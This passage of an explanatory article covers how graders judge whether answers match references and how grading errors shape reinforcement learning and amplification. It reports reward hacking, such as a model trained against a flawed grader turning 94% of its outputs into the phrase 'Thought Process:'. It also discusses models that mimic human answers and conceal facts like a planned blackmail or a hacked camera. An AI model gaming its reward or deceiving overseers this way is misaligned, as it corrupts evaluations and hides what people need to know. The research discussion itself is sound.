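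| Settling the question in the same way | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement on follow-up questions | Yes | Yes with a fixed list and reader, but not with a maximum distance | Only if no question on the list separates them |
| Serving the decision equally well, within a margin | Yes | Guaranteed only if the margin is zero | Yes |
| Being ranked equal by a judge | Only if the order of the answers makes no difference | Guaranteed if ties are identical scores that the judge gave separately | Yes, if the judge prefers neither |

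## How well do graders recognise an equivalent answer?

Grading with any of these relations requires a procedure that takes a question, a reference answer and a model's answer and returns a verdict. AI developers average these verdicts into a score when they evaluate a model. In reinforcement learning, they use each verdict as a reward, so training pushes the model towards whatever the grader accepts.

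*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines two error rates for graders. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. How much we can trust an acceptance also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a grader has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 hard questions right, the grader accepts 90 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model gets 900 right, the same grader accepts 810 correct answers and 5 wrong ones.

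### Comparing characters and words

The strictest procedure is *exact match*, which accepts an answer only if it matches the reference character for character, usually after a program has removed punctuation and very common words. It takes almost no time or money, and everyone who runs it gets the same result. But it rejects any correct answer that is worded differently.

A looser procedure, *token F1*, counts the words that an answer shares with the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Against the reference "Ana and Ben", the answer "Ana and Chen" has a precision and recall of 2/3, so it scores 0.67. "Ana" scores 0.5 and "Everyone but Chen" scores 0, so the only answer that names the wrong person scores highest.

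Bulian and colleagues found real cases in which a wrong answer scored high and an equivalent answer scored low. The reference answer to a question about two classes of problems in computer science was "NP is not equal to co-NP". A model answered "P is not equal to NP", which is a different claim, and scored 0.84. Another model gave a rise in sea level as "0.5–1.4 m", which is the same as the reference answer, "50–140 cm", and scored 0.

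In mathematics, programmers can give a grader rules that put expressions into a standard form before it compares them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, at least 99% of the answers that these rule-based graders accept are correct. But on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. One audit in the survey examined about 226,000 responses that rule-based graders had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation.

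A grader's settings strongly affect which equivalent answers it accepts. Another audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and tested four configurations of widely used graders on them. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of them. According to the survey, changing only how a program extracts the final answer can move a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Rules can also be too lenient. One grader accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

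### Aliases and the rules of quiz contests

Programmers can keep exact match and add more reference answers. As Bulian and colleagues describe, Si and colleagues did this in 2021 by searching Freebase, a large database of facts, for the names in reference answers and adding the aliases they found. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study for the point that a better answer check during training can raise test results even when the model, the data and the final test stay the same.

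Aliases help graders recognise equivalent answers that name people, places and organisations. But nobody can list in advance every description that might refer to Ana and Ben, and some aliases work for only one question. For example, "secondary school" can stand for "secondary school teachers" when the question already mentions teachers.

Li and colleagues drew instead on people with long practice in settling disputes over answers. They adapted rules from National Academic Quiz Tournaments, which runs school and college quizzes in the United States, from the television show *Jeopardy!*, and from a competition for question-answering programs. They left out rules that don't apply to text, such as those on pronunciation.

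| Rule | Question | Reference | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known aliases count | Who plays Red on *Orange Is the New Black*? | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Maria Mulgrew | Accept |
| Numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an estimate | How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | Reject |
| Less detail is fine if the essentials are there | Who discovered penicillin? | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | Accept |
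| More detail is fine if it is true | When did Morales launch his policy in the eastern lowlands? | 2009 | August 3, 2009 | Accept |
| Similar wording is not enough | Which group is likelier to have brain damage? | group A | group B | Reject |
| Irrelevant or inaccurate answers fail | Which came first, the first Super Bowl or the formation of the Premier League? | first Super Bowl | formation of the Premier League | Reject |
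| Other correct answers count | When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA Championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | Accept |

A grader can't apply two of these rules just by comparing answers. The grader can't tell from the reference "2009" whether "August 3, 2009" is right, or from "2015, 2017" that the Warriors also won in 2022. The last rule makes up for an incomplete reference, and only a grader with independent knowledge of basketball can apply it. It isn't about equivalence, since "2022" and "2015, 2017" name different years.

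Li and colleagues wrote a few examples for each rule and had the language model GPT-4 produce 4,234 more, with verdicts. When they checked fifty of these by hand, GPT-4's verdicts differed from theirs most often on numbers. For example, GPT-4 often treated "2008–2010" and "2010" as equivalent.

### What raters decided

Bulian and colleagues wanted to know how people judge one answer as a replacement for another. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and collected 23,260 ratings of pairs that exact match had rejected. Each rater saw the question, the passage, the reference as the "first answer" and a model's answer as the "second answer". The rater then answered up to four yes-or-no questions, in this order:

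1. Is the second answer completely different?
2. Would someone asking the question learn at least as much from the second answer, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does the second answer remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

The rating ended if the rater answered "yes" to the first or second question. A pair counted as equivalent only if the rater answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so the last two questions only recorded what was wrong with a near miss. The standard is one-way adequacy, so a pair can pass in one order and fail in the other. Bulian and colleagues first tried a shorter wording, which asked whether the second answer could stand in for the first, but it often confused raters. They also kept the word "equivalence" out of the task because raters might understand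 it in different ways.

Raters agreed well when they compared pairs of SQuAD answers. Two random ratings of the same pair matched 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.84. The workers who sorted whole sentences for QUASI reached only 0.46 on a similar measure. The SQuAD figures probably show how well people can agree under easy conditions, because the answers are short phrases from a single passage and raters compared only two at a time.

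Overall, raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, although exact match had rejected them all. The next table shows how accepting equivalent answers changes the scores of three question-answering systems on the SQuAD development set. The fourth column gives the scores from a classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on the ratings.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Trained classifier | Human raters |
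|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6% | 80.8% | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| XLNet | 88.6% | 94.2% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| Luke | 89.8% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

Exact match counts 10.2% of Luke's answers as wrong, but the raters rejected only 3.2%. About two thirds of Luke's apparent errors were acceptable answers, compared with about two fifths for BiDAF, a much weaker system. Exact match also puts Luke more than a point ahead of XLNet, but the raters saw almost no difference between them.

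These scores used up to six reference answers per question. With only one, Luke's F1 falls by 7.7 points and its classifier score by about 4, so a better method of comparing answers only partly makes up for the missing references.

### Training a classifier on the ratings

The classifier is a version of BERT, a small, early language model. On pairs it had not seen in training, its verdict matched the raters' 89.7% of the time. Token F1 matched them 76.0% of the time with a cut-off of 0.5 and 82.9% with the best cut-off. A symmetric version of the classifier reached only 84.6%, so the order of the two answers carries information that a grader should use.

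Seeing the question helped the classifier very little. In one comparison it was right 89.3% of the time with only the two answers, 90.7% with the question added, and 89.5% with the passage added as well. The question may still matter to whether two answers match. Both answers in each pair came from the same passage and question, so pairs whose equivalence depends on the question, like "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers", may have been rare.

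Li and colleagues then tried the classifier on ROPES, a set of questions about cause and effect. It disagreed with human judgment on 702 of 1,688 answers, or 42%. It accepted "less" for "more", "Thursday" for "Wednesday" and "planet B" for "planet A". The words in each pair appear in similar sentences, but a question about cause and effect depends on the difference between them. Exact match wrongly rejected only 102 answers. Token F1 made 51 errors with a cut-off of 0.5 and 303 with a cut-off of 0.3.

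The classifier did better in another check, agreeing with Bulian and colleagues' own judgements on 87% of 300 answers to questions from a different dataset. Still, 90% accuracy on one kind of question doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on another. Bulian and colleagues also warn that the classifier generally accepts answers with extra details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even when the passage doesn't support them.

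### Language models as matchers

A developer can also skip the special training, show a general language model the question, and ask whether an answer matches the reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with multiple-choice tests and with a model that judges answers without seeing a reference.

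Multiple choice avoids the problem of equivalence, but a model can score well above chance without being able to answer the questions. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to pick the right option from the options alone. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%.

To compare methods of grading, they used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

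π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. If two graders each accept 70% of the answers, they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them by chance. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a π of only 0.76.

A rule-based program supplied the correct verdicts for the hardest problems in MATH. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached a π of 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference, which corresponds to disagreeing with the program on roughly one answer in 65. Multiple choice reached 0.26. A grader without a reference more or less has to solve the problem, while a grader with one only has to recognise that two expressions are equivalent.

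Rules can't determine the correct verdicts when the answers are in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded nearly 1,600 responses from four models by hand. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. They allowed a 1% error in numerical answers. When an answer was more or less specific than the reference, they accepted it only if it contained everything in the reference, which is close to Bulian and colleagues' one-way standard. The better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even a model with 4 billion parameters came near this level. The strong models that judged without a reference did worse, and over 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers.

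The result covers only questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and to have a single correct answer. It therefore excludes questions such as where to eat near the station, which can have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues kept 493 of the 800 questions they had graded from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. Before the grading, a language model had already removed more than half of MMLU-Pro's questions because they depended too much on their options. The human graders also worked from the reference answer, so if it was wrong, they and the matcher could agree and both be mistaken.

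When a question has several correct answers, matching an answer to a reference can be harder than checking it directly. For example, if the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, finding a loop is easy, but deciding whether two large networks have the same shape can take a very long computation. A network that differs from the reference may also be just as good.

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether a model could game the matcher, which Chandak and colleagues had not done. They had models pad, hedge or contradict their answers. This mostly lowered the models' scores, although one small matcher gave scores that were far too high throughout.

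### Sorting a model's answers into groups

Matching also has a use where there is no reference. In their audit of five language models, Min and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, group the responses to each prompt by mutual entailment. They then measured how much the responses varied in meaning by the entropy

SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of responses in group *i*.

The audit uses six responses to each prompt and has an entropy limit of 0.3. If five responses fall into one group and one into another, the entropy is already 0.45, so a prompt stays in the audit only if the grader puts all six together. Suppose all six do mean the same, and the grader compares the first with each of the other five, wrongly separating 5% of equivalent pairs. All five comparisons then succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the truly uniform cases would drop out unnoticed.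 A grader that is too lenient instead makes a model look more certain than it is.

Min and colleagues treat an unusual result as a reason for a person to check the answer, not as proof that it is wrong. Low entropy doesn't show that the answer is right either, since a model can make the same mistake six times.

### When a grader finds no proof

In Lean, a grader can require a proof that two statements are equivalent. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used such a grader, BEq+, to score English-to-Lean translations of theorems from FormalTCS, a set of 143 theorems in theoretical computer science, each with a reference translation. BEq+ tries a fixed series of automatic proof methods to derive the translation from the reference and the reference from the translation. It returns "equivalent" if both derivations succeed and "not_proven" otherwise.

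A general-purpose AI agent had 5 of its 143 translations certified this way, and FYAN, a system of cooperating AI components, had 8. FormalTCS reports a best result of 11.2%, with a larger model and eight attempts per theorem. Either the models translate theorems very badly or the grader misses most of the good translations.

Zhao and colleagues first checked that BEq+ recognises a statement as equivalent to itself. It did so for all 21 references and all 21 model translations they tried. But when they copied a reference and changed only the name of a structure (a new type of object that the file defines), BEq+ could return "not_proven". BEq+ processes the two files separately and shares only the opening part that is word-for-word identical. After that part, it may fail to recognise that two definitions describe the same thing.

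Of the 143 references, 91 define a type of their own. All five of the agent's successes were among the other 52, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.0056. This grader will almost never accept a translation that introduces its own definition, of a network for example, even if the definition is good.

Zhao and colleagues looked closely at three reasonable translations that BEq+ had failed to certify, and the reasons were quite different:

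- One theorem was about the expected number of cycles. The reference relied on Lean's convention that dividing by zero gives zero, and the translation treated the empty case separately. A separate Lean proof shows that the two are equivalent, but it has to consider the empty and non-empty cases in turn, and BEq+ doesn't try that.
- Another was about a kind of neural network. The reference built networks from one sort of mathematical object and the translation from another, so BEq+ could not identify the two.
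- A third concerned the lowest loss that any hypothesis in a class achieves. Here the reference was at fault, because hypotheses outside the class could contribute a value of zero. If the losses in the class were 3 and 5, the reference could give 0, while the translation would correctly give 3.

"Not proved equivalent" covers all three translations. The first is equivalent to the reference, and the third is not equivalent but is better. To show that two statements differ, a grader needs a case in which one holds and the other doesn't. Zhao and colleagues give an example from another set of problems, in which the first five terms of an arithmetic series add up to 70 and the first ten to 210. A misplaced bracket in the Lean version changed these conditions to 5*a* + *kd* = 70 and 10*a* + *kd* = 210. With *a* = 28 and *kd* = −70, both new conditions hold, but the original problem requires *a*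 to be 8.4, so the two statements are not equivalent.

A grader should therefore have at least three verdicts: equivalent, not equivalent and undecided. Of the agent's 143 translations, BEq+ certified 5, left 137 unproved and found one faulty file. On these verdicts alone, between 5 and 142 of the translations could be equivalent to their references. Reporting that 3.5% are equivalent counts all 137 undecided translations as failures.

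Zhao and colleagues use a different check in their own system. A language model pairs each object, assumption and conclusion in the English text with its counterpart in Lean, and a program grades the translation by its worst pair. The check accepts only agreement that is evident at a glance. If the equivalence needs an argument, the translation goes back for repair or needs a Lean proof connecting it with the original. They reason that if they accepted equivalences that need an argument, they would have to limit the argument's length, and there is no clear place to set that limit.

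On 300 translations labelled by experts, this check caught 131 of the 150 unfaithful ones but also rejected 39 that the experts had passed. The same model, when simply asked for a verdict, caught 123 and rejected 8 that the experts had passed. Zhao and colleagues then relabelled 56 translations as unfaithful by their own stricter standard, which reduced the check's false alarms from 39 to 10. But 36 of the 56 could be shown by argument to be equivalent to the English, so the experts were hardly wrong to pass them. The two groups applied different standards of sameness, and the new labels favour a check built on the stricter one.

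### When the verdict is a reward

A common method of reinforcement learning has the model answer the same question several times and raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the average for the group. *Checking the Checkers* sets out what grading errors do to this signal. Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ⁻, whatever else the answers contain. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one ρ⁺. The difference is

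J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If J is positive, the model learns more slowly than it would from a perfect grader. If J is zero, correct and wrong answers get the same reward on average, so the model learns nothing. If J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. In one comparison on competition problems, a rule-based grader had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, which gives a J of about 0.9. A language model grader had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, which gives a J of about 0.5.

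The survey describes experiments that broadly fit this account. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when 30% were reversed.

False acceptances seem to do more harm than false rejections at the same J. At J = 0.3, a model that learned to write programs scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a perfect grader. The difference between the two is small and comes from one set of experiments. The stronger reason to worry about leniency is that real grading errors are not random, so a model can learn to produce the answers that a grader wrongly accepts.

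In one experiment, a grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". After training, accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the grader wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such damage. Similar faults occur in graders without being planted. Some language models used as graders approve a response that is only a colon or a phrase such as "Thought Process:". When researchers trained a model against one of these graders, 94% of its outputs became that phrase. Khatore and colleagues found that padding and hedging may not fool a matcher, but a model can learn tricks in training that no person would think of.

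False acceptances do not always teach a model to seek rewards it hasn't earned. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied software tests that let some wrong programs through. The errors were persistent, because the same faulty program passes the same test every time, yet the amount of reward that went to wrong programs stayed flat during training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, rewards were about 8 points higher than with better tests, while accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

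False rejections also make training less effective. In one study, correcting them raised the model's final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. Training with a strict grader also teaches a model which format the grader accepts, as well as the subject. For example, when a grader wrongly rejected answers in English, a model began to answer in Chinese.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is only a rough guide to how well it works as a reward. The survey reports that graders with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than before training, while graders with 92% or more improved it. Above that level, further accuracy may help little. One trained grader was far more accurate than a popular rule-based one, but using it as the reward raised the model's results by only 0.8 points. The model's answers also change during training, so a grader that did well on the early ones may do badly on later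 ones.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that, in general, trainers can't tell from the rewards alone whether a grader is accepting wrong answers. If the grader accepts "Ana", for example, the trainer sees the same reward whether or not "Ana" is correct. A rising average reward may therefore mean that the model has improved or that it has found more wrong answers that pass.

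Moya and colleagues therefore separately check whether some of the answers are correct and use the results to correct the training. They prove that this can make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely at the same time, provided the correction is stronger than the effect of the faulty reward. Experiments with simple learning problems and with a language model support the result. It also matters which answers are checked. To remedy strict grading, *TinyV* sends an answer to a second grader only when the first has rejected it. This recovers many good answers but cannot catch wrong ones that the first grader has accepted.

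## When is a model's answer as good as the human answer it was trained on?

In amplification, the trainers compare the model's unaided answer with one that a person wrote with the model's help. They have to decide how closely the two should match, because a model that copies everything will also copy clumsy wording and omissions. The person may also be wrong, so the model's answer could be better.

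### Copying answers and rewarding good ones

Let M be the model and Amp(M) a person who can consult M. If training made M's answers match Amp(M)'s perfectly, M would answer like a person who can consult M. The M which that person consults would also answer like a person who can consult M, and so on. Researchers call this imaginary tree of people consulting people *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH", and use it to study what amplification could do with unlimited computing power.

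Real models copy imperfectly, and the way trainers measure the mismatch determines which errors remain. A common measure is the *log loss*, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that M gives to the answer the person actually wrote. Suppose that Ana and Ben can open the server room, and that the person varies the wording and makes a mistake 10% of the time. Here are two imperfect copies:

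| Answer | Person | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana and Ben" | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| "Everyone but Chen" | 40% | 1% | 30% |
| "Ana and Chen" (wrong) | 10% | 1% | 30% |
| Log loss | 0.94 | 2.31 | 1.06 |

The second model has a much lower loss, even though it is wrong 30% of the time and the first model is wrong only 1% of the time. The first model's loss is high mainly because it hardly ever uses the person's other wording. Even a perfect copy, with a loss of 0.94, would repeat the person's mistake in one answer out of ten. Paul Christiano has argued against mimicry because a model that cannot copy perfectly has to make some errors, and training it to copy doesn't favor harmless ones.

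The trainers could instead reward M whenever its answer is at least as good as the person's. If the judge recognises both correct wordings, the first model's average reward is 0.99 and the second's is 0.70. M can also do better than the person, because the trainers don't penalise it for leaving out the mistake. Christiano and the research organisation Ought moved from imitation towards a version of amplification that rewards answers people approve of.

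A model optimized for human approval may give answers that are convincing but false. If a judge can't check who has access, they may prefer "Ana, Ben and Chen, according to last month's audit" to their own list, even if there was no audit. A model trained only to imitate people isn't rewarded for inventing an audit unless people do so too. Some researchers would therefore use imitation wherever it works and approval only where it doesn't.

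Small errors that a tolerant comparison accepts also add up when people build new answers from the model's earlier ones. Suppose a company has ten offices with ten departments each, and the trainers accept the model's count of people with access if it is within one of the person's count. A person who adds up the model's counts for ten departments can be off by ten, so the model's total for the office can be off by eleven. A person who adds up ten of those office totals can be off by 110, and the model's total for the company can be off by 111. Random errors would partly cancel, but a consistent one, such as always leaving out the caretaker, would not.

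### Combining imitation with debate

Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020 to train a model with both kinds of signal. His scheme takes the reward from debate, in which two sides argue before a judge, but the debaters are copies of Amp(M) rather than of M. For the server room, a round might go like this:

1. A person consulting M writes an argument that includes an answer, such as "Ana and Ben, because they hold the keys."
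2. The trainers compare M's own output with that argument and train M to reduce the difference.
3. Amp(M) decides whether the argument is a sufficient answer to the question. If it is, the debate ends.
4. If it isn't, the other side responds. When the debate is over, M is also rewarded according to who won.

If Amp(M) always accepts the first argument, the scheme is plain imitative amplification. The longer the debates last, the more it resembles pure debate. Trainers can also reduce the weight of either signal to zero as training goes on.

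The imitation and debate signals treat a change of wording differently. If M produces "Everyone but Chen", the imitation signal counts against it, while a debate judge who knows the team would have no reason to object. The test in the third step checks whether an answer is sufficient, without comparing it to a reference answer. If the person asking just wants to be let in, "Ana" would pass. Hubinger mostly wanted the process to end up close to amplification, so by the end of training M would be learning the person's wording again.

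One critic questioned whether the arguments for debate still apply when a person plays the game on the model's advice, since the best advice may differ from the best move. Suppose a person playing rock-paper-scissors dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock a third of the time. Good play means using each move a third of the time, so the model should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. Hubinger accepted that his scheme might not lead to the same result as debate, but he was not very worried because he expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly the same in the long run.

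### Honest answers and predicted answers

Hubinger's scheme still relies on people to write or judge answers, and they may be wrong without anyone noticing. Christiano took up this problem in a series of posts in 2021. He imagines training a model on videos and people's answers to questions about them, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" The trainers hope that the model will learn to predict events and then translate its predictions into ordinary language. But a model that can predict events can also predict what people will say, so it could instead answer every question by working out how a person would answer it.

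Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) states the difference more formally. Let *x* be the input, such as a video, *q* the question, and D(*x*) everything the model deduces from the video. The two models are

M⁺(*x*, *q*) = f⁺(*q*, D(*x*)) and M⁻(*x*, *q*) = f⁻(*q*, D(*x*)).

The honest translation f⁺ turns the question into a logical statement in the model's internal language, finds the answer among the model's deductions, and puts it into words. The mimicking translation f⁻ treats the question as a string of characters. It searches the deductions for a statement about how a person would reply to that string, and outputs that reply.

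Suppose the key register lists Ana and Ben, but the video briefly shows Chen copying Ben's key. A person who missed this answers "Ana and Ben", and so does M⁻, while M⁺ answers "Ana, Ben and Chen". But the two models may give exactly the same answer to every question that the person gets right. If so, we can't distinguish the models by comparing their answers to those questions with the person's, whether we compare characters, denotations or usefulness.

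When the person is wrong, comparing the models' answers with the person's favours M⁻, the model that predicts what the person will say. Suppose that in such cases M⁻ gives the person's answer a probability of 99% and M⁺ gives it 1%. Each case then multiplies the odds in favour of M⁻ by 99, which is about 6.6 bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds. Even an initial advantage of 9,000 bits for M⁺ would be gone after about 1,360 such cases. Christiano concludes that if trainers keep adding data with occasional mistakes and do nothing about them, they will end up with the predictor.

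The damage appears later, on questions that people get badly wrong. Suppose someone is going to blackmail Alice tomorrow and the model predicts it. When asked, M⁺ will mention the blackmail, but M⁻ will conceal it if the people it imitates would have been deceived.

### Attempts to favour the honest model

Christiano also expected training to favor M⁻ initially, because it may be simpler. His analysis treats training as a search for the simplest model that fits the data, where each extra bit needed to specify a model halves its prior probability. In his illustration, both models share a description of the world that takes about a trillion bits. The honest translation takes another 10,000 bits to specify what ordinary language means, while the mimicking one takes only another 1,000, because it can use the predicted people's own understanding of language.

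His proposed remedy was to make the honest translation pay for itself. The model gets two outputs, one honest and one mimicking, and the prior describes it in two stages:

1. Half of the world description and both translations cost N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. The other half, which includes everything about how people answer, would normally cost N/2 bits. But the prior allows only versions in which the two outputs agree on a small set of questions that people answered correctly.

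If only one in 2^10,000 possible descriptions of people has them using language correctly, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits in the second stage. The total is then N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the mimicking model alone.

That only makes the two equally likely. To favour the honest model, Christiano would add questions that people first answered wrongly, with answers corrected by a more careful process that used more evidence and AI help. A model that predicts people's first answers would no longer fit the data. A model could fit by predicting the careful process instead, but if that process takes 2,000 bits to specify, the total is N + 2,000 bits and the honest model is more likely. Christiano called these assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

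#### Hubinger's objections

Hubinger tested the remedy as a contest in which a defender proposes a prior and an attacker looks for an unwanted model that is at least as likely under it. He first asked whether a remedy is needed, since a model that describes people has to contain a lot of information about language, which the honest translation might reuse. This information would be hard to reuse if the model described people neuron by neuron. If the model described how people reason, including their biases, the simplest way to reuse that description would copy their mistakes too.

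He then found several ways to defeat the remedy. An attacker can use the second stage to impose other conditions, such as requiring the description of the world to be consistent. Suppose consistency alone supplies 4,000 of the 10,000 bits about language. Agreement between the outputs can then save only the other 6,000, and the honest model again needs 4,000 more bits than its rival. A stronger condition would require the model to predict one part of each training input from the rest. This might supply nearly all the bits about language, so agreement would save almost nothing.

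In response, Hubinger proposed checking agreement on all possible inputs instead of just the training data. But people would answer many of those inputs wrongly, so the check can apply only to questions that a person should be able to understand. This creates a new loophole he called "rocks for brains", in which the model describes a person who understands nothing. The check then never applies, so the outputs don't have to agree and the saving disappears.

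The model could also describe people who avoid situations that are hard to predict. For instance, a description of people who always choose not to live for a million years doesn't need to include what they would say at that age. Hubinger found a modification that he thought would about halve what the model gains from this trick, but he doubted that anyone could implement it exactly in a neural network.

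He considered the problem with the training data probably fatal to Christiano's version and "rocks for brains" fatal to his own. He thought the most promising solution was to require agreement only on basic facts about the world, provided someone could define these simply without describing a person. Both analyses are about idealised priors, so we can't infer from them how often actual training produces a predictor of human answers.

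#### Does a question have one honest answer?

Requiring the two outputs to agree assumes that they should give the same answer whenever the person is right. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that a question often has many honest answers. Much of answering is choosing which truths are relevant and useful, which depends on what the asker cares about. The honest model would still have to predict the person to choose the same answer from a huge number of honest ones. "Ana" and "Ana and Ben" are both honest answers to our question, and the key register doesn't determine which one a colleague would give.

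Christiano replied that he would ask people whether one answer is much more wrong than another, and train the model to avoid the definitely wrong answers rather than to reproduce one particular answer. He would also relax the agreement requirement, so that the honest output only has to look plausible by the standards of the mimicking one. "Ana" and "Ana and Ben" could then both be acceptable.

This fits a rule in his original proposal, that trainers should use a comparison only when they are confident that one answer is better. Suppose a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one behind a table. The wrong label does no harm if the model has no information about that chair either, but it does if the model counted correctly and the trainers marked it down. Trainers can therefore tolerate errors that the model can't identify. When two answers seem about equally good, trainers can leave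 out the comparison and lose only a little training data.

Christiano had suggested that a debate could settle which answer is most useful, with the honest model supplying the facts. The commenter was not fully satisfied, because people would still have to judge usefulness and a model could learn to predict their judgments, so the same problem might arise again. Hubinger was more optimistic. He proposed training on narrow questions where the honest answer and the human answer are the same, then relying on the model to generalise to open ones. The commenter doubted that this would work, because learning which statements are true doesn't necessarily teach a model which true statement to give as its answer.

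### When the model and the person describe the world differently

So far, the honest model has only had to put its deductions into words. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, another of the 2021 posts, Christiano considers a model whose picture of the world lacks the things people's words refer to. It might classify plants without a category for trees, or represent small parts that join and separate instead of whole objects.

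He describes the person's picture by a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives what one would observe in each. The AI has its own S′, P′ and O′, but both make the same kinds of observations, such as videos. A function called Answer turns a question and a distribution over S into words. An idealised person who observes ω gives

HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω)).

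That is, the person works out which histories could have produced the observation and answers on that basis. The intended model reasons with its own picture and then translates the result into the person's terms with a map *c* from S′ to S:

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = ω))).

A question and answer pair denotes a set of the person's worlds. The answer is true in those of the AI's worlds that the map *c* sends into this set, so we can't find them from the pair alone. Claypoole and colleagues turn each pair into a single assertion, which makes clear what the pair means in the person's vocabulary, but we still need *c* to find the AI's worlds in which the assertion is true.

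Suppose the lock on the server room restarts at three every morning and opens for anyone for one minute. The person's eight worlds record only whether each team member can open the door, while the AI's worlds also include the restart. One map from the AI's worlds to the person's could send a world with a nightly restart to AB, because only Ana and Ben have keys. Another could send it to ABC, because anyone can open the door during the restart. "Ana and Ben", read as a complete list, is then true in that world under the first map and false under the second. If all the training questions are about locks that never restart, we can't tell from them which map the model has learned.

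#### What gets lost

Both maps discard the restart. Under the first, a building with a faulty lock and a building with a sound one both become AB, so someone who asks only about the team's access gets the same answer for both. In Christiano's example, an AI represents bacteria, but people have no concept of them. The map drops the bacteria, and the course of an illness looks like chance to people. It is also unclear whether the map should call Alice "sick" or "not sick" if she has a few unusual bacteria that won't make her ill. A better reply might explain the complication, but that goes beyond translating into the person's existing concepts.

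Christiano expected this loss to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable, though he was not certain. An AI's plan could involve tiny machines that people can't conceive of, and everything might look under control in their terms when it isn't. But things people don't understand are a problem for them only if they have consequences that people do understand, and an honest model could report those. If the machines influenced people's decisions, for example, the model could report that the decisions were being biased without explaining how the machines worked. This relies on people having help about as capable as the AI in question.

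#### Translation by way of the camera

Christiano was more worried about a shortcut. Instead of learning *c*, a model can work out what the camera would show and then infer what a person would conclude from it:

*c*\*(*s*′) = P(*s* | O(*s*) = O′(*s*′)).

Learning *c*\* needs only the two pictures of the world, so it may be simpler than learning *c*, which could be very complicated. The two translations differ when the observations are misleading. If someone has hacked the camera to show a cat, *c* gives "the camera has been hacked", while *c*\* gives "there is a cat in the room". Christiano doubted that the two-output remedy would help here, because the honest model has to learn *c* as well as language.

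He considered several ways to rule out the shortcut:

- A good translation should be roughly continuous. If the camera is hacked slightly differently, so that the picture flickers, *c*\* jumps from "cat" to "hacked", but *c* doesn't. The difficulty is to say which of the AI's internal states are close to each other without using the shortcut to find out.
- AI assistants could collect so much additional evidence that predicting all of it becomes harder than learning *c*. However, an AI might be able to predict what its assistants would do without modelling every detail.
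- People could score answers in a way that penalises uncertainty. The shortcut has to spread its probability over everything that fits the observations, so the intended model could do better. But a third kind of model, which gives whatever answer is likely to score highest, would beat both.

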